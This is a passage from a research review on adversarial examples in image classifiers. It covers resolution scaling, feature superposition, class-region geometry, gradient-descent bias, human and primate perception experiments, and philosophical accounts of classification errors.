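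It is harder to establish whether people resist adversarial perturbations, because researchers cannot run a gradient attack on a person's visual system. The distance from a photograph to the nearest one that a person would misjudge cannot be judged from everyday experience. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision needs large changes to be fooled, then no very smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can produce the full range of natural images. Their own generator had only 100 inputs, so the limits it gives on robustness are loose enough to be compatible with robust human vision.

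### How vulnerability changes with resolution

Even if the theorems do not apply to photographs, larger pictures may still be easier to attack in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten generators. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the subject stayed the same while the number of pixel values changed. For each collection and size, they trained four types of network under four conditions (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal), which made 192 networks in all.

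For each network, they used PGD to look for the smallest change that would fool it, and recorded the size of change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table shows the results for the most robust network at each size, as a typical change per colour value in brightness steps of 1/255. The targeted figures are averages over the target classes.

| Pictures | Untargeted, 64 pixels | Untargeted, 400 pixels | Targeted, 64 pixels | Targeted, 400 pixels |
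|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

Larger pictures needed a smaller change per value to cause an error in all three collections, and the best defences did not remove this trend. Forcing a particular wrong answer took a change about one and a half to two times as large as causing any error. The difference between the two shrank as the pictures grew. The ratio also fell between the smallest and largest sizes for seeds and food, but for AI-generated pictures it fell and then rose.

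Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra distance needed for a targeted attack should become negligible in high dimensions. If every class fills at least a share V of the cube, reaching a chosen class adds an L2 distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), which is 1.5 for 1,000 equal classes at any resolution. But the theorem also assumes that each class's density stays bounded as resolution increases, and the team's own measurements of localised classes contradict this. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental result, even though the two mostly agree.

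If concentration kept the L2 distance to an error constant, going from 64 to 400 pixels a side would divide the change per value by 6.25. If the additional pixels were only copies and the classifiers were as robust as possible, the change per value would stay the same. The actual reductions fell between the two, at factors of 2.4 to 4.7. The square-root rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived from networks' random starting weights also predicts a factor of 6.25, so we cannot tell from the trend whether geometry or network design is responsible.

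Better training might weaken this trend. The study's adversarial training stopped each attack as soon as the network made a mistake, so the network trained mainly on images that had barely crossed its decision boundary. Stronger adversarial training removed a similar trend in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

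## How networks represent classes: overlapping features and very large class regions

If geometry does not rule out a robust classifier for photographs, something else must explain why ordinary training fails to produce one. Some researchers look for the explanation in how a network stores features, and others in the range of images it assigns to a class. A third group has proved that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

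### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, which define a point in 20-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can store more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when most features are absent from most images, because few overlapping features are then active at once.

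Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, pointed out that the overlap gives an attacker an opening. If feature j has strength a_j and direction v_j, the network's reading of feature i is

a_i + Σ a_j (v_i · v_j), summed over all the other features j.

The product v_i · v_j is the overlap between two directions, and it is zero if they are at right angles.

If a network represents 100 features as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible, the typical overlap between two features is about 0.2, positive for some pairs and negative for others. For simplicity, assume every overlap is exactly 0.2 in size. An attacker can raise one feature's reading by shifting each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up or down depending on the sign of its overlap with the target. Each shift adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.99,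 which makes an absent feature look fully present. Shifts with random signs would typically change the reading by only 0.1.

The attacker's change has an L2 norm of about 0.5, so it could move the reading by at most 0.5 if all the directions were at right angles.

Networks can suppress ordinary interference between features by subtracting a constant from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. Subtracting 0.5 removes the effect of two other active features, which add at most 0.4, but the attack still leaves a reading of 0.49.

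Elhage and colleagues noted that when features are rare enough, overlapping them gives the lowest average error even with unlimited training data. A network could therefore be vulnerable without overfitting, and more data might not help.

### Changing the overlap in small networks

Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to reproduce a list of input values after passing it through a narrower layer. An attack on such a network increases the reproduction error instead of changing a class. The networks' vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

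In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment, using 100 features in 20 units. They controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data, training 30 networks with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time. As features became rarer, networks stored more of them per dimension, and attacks with an L2 norm 10% of the average input's did more damage. However, vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

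Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, so this result alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also trained networks adversarially and measured their superposition. These networks stored fewer features per dimension at a given rarity. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the feature directions are arranged seems to matter as well as how many there are.

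Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which each input contained evidence for several classes and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, PGD found adversarial examples, and its perturbations pointed in almost exactly the directions predicted from the overlaps between features.

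The experiments also suggest that attacks can transfer between networks because the same correlations in the data shaped both. When evidence for the different classes was independent, networks with different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised the figure to 33%. With a stronger pattern of correlations, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

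### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody can yet count the features in a real image classifier or change their overlap directly, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learnt directions, and reasoned that more superposition would make this harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition.

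Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for this, but adversarial training may also make a network ignore fine detail, which could simplify its activity whether or not the directions overlap less. In the last stage, PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks exploit many features at once, but a single gradient sign step raised it only to 128. Single steps also fool undefended networks, so an attack may not need to activate many extra features there.

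*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found a conflicting result using a different proxy. It also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" from each feature's share of the total activity. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while one with 70% and three with 10% each count as about 2.6. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small. When the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, it increased the number and still improved robustness. Superposition in this sense therefore cannot be the general cause of vulnerability. Less harmful overlaps might explain how a robust network can hold more features, but counting features cannot show whether the overlaps are less harmful.

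Stevinson and colleagues could measure overlap directly only in the weights that produce the class scores. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before those weights. They then used the weights alone to predict how an attack that turns a truck into a car would affect the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

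Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten dimensions just before the output layer (a ResNet-18 has 512), and attacks still defeat them. Overlap between the class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability, though features may overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

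Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, may make the overlap worse. In vision transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The higher correlation shows that overlap shaped the attacks more, but it doesn't measure how often they succeeded.

### The images that a network assigns to a class

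Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and run gradient ascent until the class's probability passes 90%. For an ordinary network, this produces fooling images that still look like noise.

They summarised how widely the samples vary with the participation ratio,

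(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of values in an image and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3. With variances of 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction.

| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
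|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Samples from a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard network.

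CLIP has no fixed classes, so they collected images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters, so the size of the set depends little on the caption's meaning. However, photographs usually have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a short caption that describes them. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude most real photographs of bedrooms, so the set is a poor match for the images CLIP would classify as bedrooms.

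### Why a large class region would be close to every image

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction must come close to nearly every image. They model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds that much to the squared distance, and the second term covers any remaining distance within its own dimensions.

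With D = 3,072 and R = 20, the formula gives these distances:

| Dimensions of the set | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 3,060 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

The standard network's set would be much closer to a random image than a 20-dimensional set would be, but reducing the dimension from 3,060 to 250 would restore almost all of the distance. If the model fully explained robustness, the most robust networks would be about as hard to fool as networks with 20-dimensional sets, yet attacks on the most robust networks still succeed for more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images.

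One reason for the mismatch is that an attack only has to put a wrong class first, without reaching 90% confidence.

### How much the starting noise affects the estimate

Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. A standard network becomes confident after only a small change, so each sample stays almost identical to its starting noise. The ratio of 3,060 therefore mostly describes the noise. If the searches had started from photographs, the ratio would probably have been close to that of the photographs.

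In the strict mathematical sense, these sets have 3,072 dimensions for every network. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it gives one image 95%, it gives more than 90% to all images within some small distance. People likewise still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel. The ratio instead measures how evenly the samples vary across the directions.

But starting from noise does not explain the difference between networks, because these searches all began the same way. For the most robust networks, the searches had to remove most of the noise's variation, which is a real difference in how the networks respond. Salvatore and colleagues also started some searches from photographs, and the distances were slightly shorter but varied between networks in much the same way. They did not use these searches to check participation ratios.

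The figure for people is also uncertain, because it comes from photographs in a dataset, and people would recognise cats in drawings, photographic negatives and noisy pictures too. If colour values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding slight noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, raises the ratio only from 10 to about 11. Drawings and unusual colours might raise it more. Even so, nobody would accept static as a picture of a cat, so the network's set certainly includes a great many images that people would reject.

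### What a correlation across 18 networks can show

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have class regions with a lower participation ratio (a measure of effective dimension) and a greater distance from random noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. The search method partly creates the link between ratio and distance, because a search that moves only a short way from noise keeps most of the noise's variation, which keeps the ratio high.

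The correlation does not show that a large set causes vulnerability, because nobody changed the participation ratio on its own. Adversarial training could lower the ratio and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. It also lowers confidence, so a fixed 90% threshold excludes more images for a robust network than for a standard one. A better test would be to train a network with a direct penalty on the ratio and then attack it.

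Some details also weaken the claim that robustness requires a low ratio. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, although its ratio was 3,016 for frogs and at least 1,397 for every class. The network with 71% robust accuracy had its lowest ratios for horses (140), dogs (133) and deer (80), and its samples for those classes were recognisable animals. A low ratio therefore seems more closely tied to whether samples look right to people than to whether small attacks fail.

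### Gradient descent can choose a fragile network

Gradient descent tends to reach only some of the weight settings that fit the training images. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that this tendency can produce a fragile two-layer ReLU network even when a robust one exists. Their result covers only adversarial perturbations of the training examples.

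Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended this analysis to new data. In their model, inputs with d values fall into k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights move towards those of a network that classifies new inputs well. But an L2 change of about √(d/k) fools this network on almost every input, even though another network of the same type resists changes of up to √d/8.

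Their explanation compares two rules. Take 10,000 values and 100 clusters, and an input at the centre of a cluster in the positive class:

- **One unit for each cluster.** The unit for this cluster outputs 2 and all the others output 0. Its weights have an L2 norm of 0.04, so an attacker needs a change of 50 to bring the score to zero.
- **A single weighted sum.** The rule adds up evidence for all the positive clusters and subtracts evidence for all the negative ones. The score is 1, and the weights have an L2 norm of 0.1, so a change of 10 is enough.

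The weighted sum lets the attacker use all 100 cluster directions at once, although the input belongs to only one cluster. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained networks have the same weakness, even though they are not linear. The harmful direction depends on the data, not on the particular input or network. One perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, therefore works on nearly all inputs, which accounts for universal perturbations, and on every network that the training can approach, which accounts for transfer.

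The trained network has low test error and the labels contain no mistakes, so overfitting is not the cause here. The theorem holds for any network width, so a wider network would not solve the problem by itself.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps on similar data and proved that each hidden unit learns roughly the average of all the cluster centres in a class. If the training labels name the cluster instead of just the class, each unit learns a single cluster and the network becomes robust. The proofs assume that the input has far more dimensions than there are clusters and that the starting weights are very small.

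Training on finer labels also helped on real images. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were divided into two groups of five, a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels was better at resisting attacks meant to change the predicted group than one trained only on the two groups. Sorting MNIST digits into odd and even gave a similar result. But these finer labels are not enough to make a classifier robust, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and still fail under attack, as do ImageNet classifiers with 1,000.

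Even when gradient descent converges toward a robust network, it may take too long to reach it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and the paper proved that the boundary's distance from 0 almost always shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the distance remaining after 1,000 steps would halve only by about step 1,000,000. The paper also cites a proof by Min and Vidal that replacing ReLU with a different activation function lets gradient flow find robust networks on clustered data, so the bias depends on the network's design as well as the training method.

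### Where the explanations conflict

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The proofs about gradient descent show that a network can be fragile without a shortage of dimensions. The data in Li and colleagues' model have far more dimensions than clusters, and the network has enough units to give each cluster its own, but training still mixes the clusters together. In both accounts, a network's answer depends on many directions unrelated to the image, but the accounts differ on whether a shortage of dimensions forces this dependence.

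Both accounts also change what a non-robust feature is. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine several robust features into one fragile feature. Crawford and colleagues had argued the reverse, that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones.

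Salvatore and colleagues object that if vulnerability came only from non-robust features, robust networks would ignore those features without shrinking the whole set of images they assign to a class. But ignoring faint patterns would also shrink the set, because it would then take a larger and more organised change to an image to make the network confident in a class. A smaller set is therefore compatible with both explanations.

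Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features, using the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested. With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 features at two of those levels. But the weak features had a maximum value of 0.2, and the attacks had an L2 norm of about 0.9 or more, large enough to overwhelm any of them. The weak features also contributed about 900 times less to the error than the strong ones, so dropping them barely increased it. By contrast, a classifier that stops using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues usually loses accuracy.

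## Comparison with human vision

When a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon", researchers count this as an error because people still see a panda. Only a few groups have shown adversarial inputs to participants and recorded their answers. Their experiments suggest that people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, but usually much more weakly.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

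Researchers can't compute gradients through a brain, so they build perturbations on networks and test whether they transfer to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used ten convolutional networks with a filter in front that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit, to make the networks confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage.

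Each of 38 participants saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, some pictures had the perturbation upside down, which added as much noise but almost never fooled the networks. Participants made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and reports a difference in error rates of 4 to 9 percentage points.

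A perturbation could cause errors just by hiding useful detail, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both available answers were wrong. For example, participants saw an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, participants chose the perturbation's target class more often than the 50% expected by chance, so the perturbation had pushed them towards a particular answer. But hidden detail may still explain some of the extra errors in the main test. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog test, 50 new participants got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

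### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can tell how a network labels an adversarial input. They told 1,800 online participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and in most of their eight experiments asked them to guess the labels. The pictures included the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and Athalye and colleagues' 3D objects.

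An earlier study reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed its data and calculated how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
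| Regular patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Regular patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static: which of eight images fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the test with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures averages one match, so two matches count as above chance. The method also counts half of the participants with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, under this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on at least half the pictures.

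How often participants agreed with the network also depended on the alternative labels they were offered. One fooling image shows a bright orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives because these objects can contain a similar curve. Across ten such images, agreement was 28.5%, against 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%. Choosing tempting alternatives by hand makes low agreement more likely, but the network had all of those classes available too and still gave its label more than 99% confidence.

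In another of their experiments, participants chose which of three new static-like images matched a label, and they agreed with the network no more often than chance. The researchers also tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the alternative labels were plausible. The networks therefore have something in common that people do not share, although people can recognise a colour or texture typical of the class in some fooling images.

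Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot express that difference, and neither can a participant who has to choose one of the given labels. Borji included a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2/255 to 16/255, much closer to the usual limits. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and could look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, participants might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The researchers had perturbed one picture towards "cat" and the other towards another class, such as "truck".

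With perturbations of 2/255, participants chose the picture that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The bias was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured picture 85.3% of the time. If we assume that the perturbation decided some choices and the rest were random, it decided about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

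This test is unusually sensitive because the omelette itself gives participants no reason to prefer either picture. When they only had to classify a perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. At the same perturbation limit, the attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on most image pairs. Neither attack used the target's internal workings, but the tasks differed, so the comparison is only rough.

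### Larger changes that people report as another animal

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed that the choice of network matters a great deal. They made perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with adversarially trained versions, then showed 119 people the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each. Participants chose among nine animal categories, so guessing would match a given target about 11% of the time.

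Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those from a network trained against L2 changes of 3 were far more effective. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original label. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same budget had no such effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

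An L2 change of 30, spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 values, alters each value by about 20 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so recognisable pictures of different animals can be much closer together than photographs usually are. The experiment shows that people change their answers, but it doesn't show that they make mistakes, because "frog" may be a fair answer if the altered dog has the features of a frog.

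This doubt can arise at smaller budgets too. Some of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked at 8/255 no longer showed the labelled object clearly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that when changes of this size fooled one defended model, they often altered what people would see, though this is the author's own observation and was not tested with participants.

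### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) targeted neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex with adversarial perturbations. This area is a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They recorded from 21 sites there. Each day for six days, they used a network model of these sites to design perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and refitted the model to the recorded responses.

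Sensitivity was measured as how far a perturbation moved a neural site's response, relative to how much that response normally varied between pictures. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them.

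An L2 change slightly above 2.5 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its favourite. Spread evenly, that change is less than two brightness steps per value. With a change of 10, sites fired at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite classes. In a separate test, people judging whether a picture had a perturbation of size 1 were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

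The experiment did not test the monkey's choices, so it doesn't show that the monkey would misidentify the pictures. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 sites. A perturbation that moves only one site, by a full unit, shifts the average by 0.01, while one that moves every site by 0.1 shifts it by 0.1. Behaviour can therefore be stable even when individual neurons are sensitive, and unstable even when they are fairly insensitive. Guo and colleagues suggest that either the brain corrects such errors when it combines signals from many neurons, or primate recognition is less robust than it seems.

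Computer models of the brain cannot settle this either. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to brain scans of four people. Tiny perturbations greatly changed the brain responses predicted by ordinary networks, while the predictions of adversarially trained networks were more stable. The experiment did not measure the brain's actual responses to these perturbations.

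### People against robust classifiers

Adversarial training makes networks respond more like people in some ways, but large differences remain. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) compares 60 people with robust ImageNet classifiers. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures to which two classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures from six pairings of four classifiers, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture.

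On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier predicted individual people's answers with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy. The majority vote of other people predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The classifiers' scores look worse than they are, because exactly one of the two must match each answer, so their average has to be 50% however good they are. The result still shows that each model made many confident choices that people rejected, and that none was clearly closer to people than the others.

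Another 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were not small perturbations of photographs, so the gap reflects a more general difference in where people and models draw the line between classes. Models can differ from people in this way even if they resist small changes.

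### Whether using a predictive pattern is a mistake

Ilyas and colleagues found that some perturbations contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary photographs. That suggests a defence of the network's answer:

1. The network's task is to predict the class of a picture.
2. In ordinary photographs, a certain faint pattern accompanies frogs.
3. Using a reliable sign of a class is a sound way to predict it.
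4. An attacker adds the frog pattern to a photograph of a dog.
5. The network's answer, "frog", is therefore not a mistake.

A sound method can produce a false answer. A doctor who trusts a forged test result may have reasoned well and still be wrong about the patient. Likewise, a network may label a photograph of a dog as a frog because it contains a pattern that usually indicates frogs. The label is still wrong, because the attacker has broken the usual connection between the pattern and frogs. That connection shows at most that the network's answer had some basis.

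Even if the faint pattern is a real sign of another class, the picture also contains strong evidence of a dog. Reliable signs of two different classes should make a classifier less certain, but ordinary networks often give the wrong answer with very high confidence.

Another view is that human judgement defines the task. People chose the classes and labelled the photographs, so "dog" means whatever people would call a dog, and an answer they reject is wrong. This works well for fooling images, which show no real object that could determine the correct label. But Elsayed and colleagues object that if human answers defined the truth, nobody could make an adversarial example for people. They give the comparison of asking whether a number is prime, where the correct answer doesn't depend on what a hurried person says. In their experiment, they treated the label people gave the unaltered photograph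 as correct and assumed that the perturbation was too small to change the correct label.

### Buckner's artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed in 2020 that some of the patterns networks use are artefacts, rather than real properties of the objects or random noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Examples include lens flare and the Doppler effect, which makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch although the horn itself does not.

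Artefacts can be informative. If you approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding smooth waves together, the result overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there, and adding more waves makes it narrower without removing it. Whether such an artefact is useful depends on the purpose, and people can use it safely only if they understand what causes it.

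Optical illusions offer a similar comparison. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that illusions often exploit processing that normally makes perception more accurate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. A ruler reveals the error, and Buckner recommends a comparable check for networks, which is to see whether very different methods find the same pattern. If they do, the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

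The evidence on non-robust features is mixed by this standard. Networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images also did well on a separately collected test set, which suggests that the patterns are not specific to one dataset. But Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, which is consistent with some of the patterns being artefacts of a training method.

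### A hidden mark on a moth

A thought experiment helps test both views. Suppose two species of moth look identical to people, but genetic tests can tell them apart. One species has a wing texture that changes pixel values in photos by 1/255, too little for anyone to see. A classifier learns to detect this texture and identifies the species correctly 99% of the time, while experts can only guess from the photos.

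The view that human judgement sets the standard is more plausible if people decide only the question, in this case which species the moth belongs to, and the answer depends on facts about the moth. If human judgement also settled the answer, the classifier would be wrong whenever the experts disagreed with it, which is hard to accept because the genetic test supports the classifier. On this view, human eyesight is only evidence about the answer, and it is very good evidence for dogs but useless for these moths.

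If someone edits the texture into a photograph of the other species, the classifier gives the wrong answer, and the genetic test confirms the error without relying on what people see. A pattern can therefore be real and useful for classification even though it is easy to forge.

On Buckner's account, we need to find out where the texture comes from. It might come from the camera of a museum that photographed every specimen of one species, rather than from the wings. The classifier would then score just as well on new photographs from that camera but fail on photographs from another. Ordinary test accuracy could not distinguish this artefact from a real marking, but testing on photographs from several cameras could. The forger could still exploit a real marking, so separating artefacts from real patterns would not by itself make a classifier robust.

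### Whether human vision shows that robustness is possible

People classify photographs accurately and seem to ignore small perturbations, which suggests that no fundamental limit prevents a classifier from doing both. This argument is weak because nobody has measured how people respond to the perturbations most likely to fool them. Experiments on people used perturbations designed to fool networks, and such transfer attacks can badly underestimate vulnerability. On MNIST, for example, the smallest changes that fooled one of Szegedy and colleagues' networks rarely fooled networks trained on other images of digits.

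The known gap between people's and networks' sensitivity to small perturbations is still large. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, even the most effective network's perturbations required an L2 budget of about 9 to make people choose the target more than 10% of the time. A change of 1/255 in every value of such a picture has an L2 norm of only 1.5, but changes of that size reduced an undefended CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet to about 1%.

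The human results are compatible with some geometric limit on robustness. If a picture's typical pixel value is 0.5, the L2 change of 30 that altered most people's answers is about 15% of the picture's L2 norm. A limit near that size would still allow classifiers far more robust than today's.

Zhou and Firestone note that very fine perturbations may fail to fool people because human eyesight cannot detect them, not because people have better concepts of pandas and gibbons. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight cannot explain cases in which people clearly see a change and ignore it, such as attacks that alter an object's colour or pose.

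Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences between people and networks that might matter. People learn from richer experience than labelled photographs, use vision for many tasks, perceive objects in three dimensions, and have brains with many feedback connections. They cite studies in which adding some of these properties made networks more robust. The experiments on people do not show which of these properties matters most, or whether adding them would make networks as robust as people.
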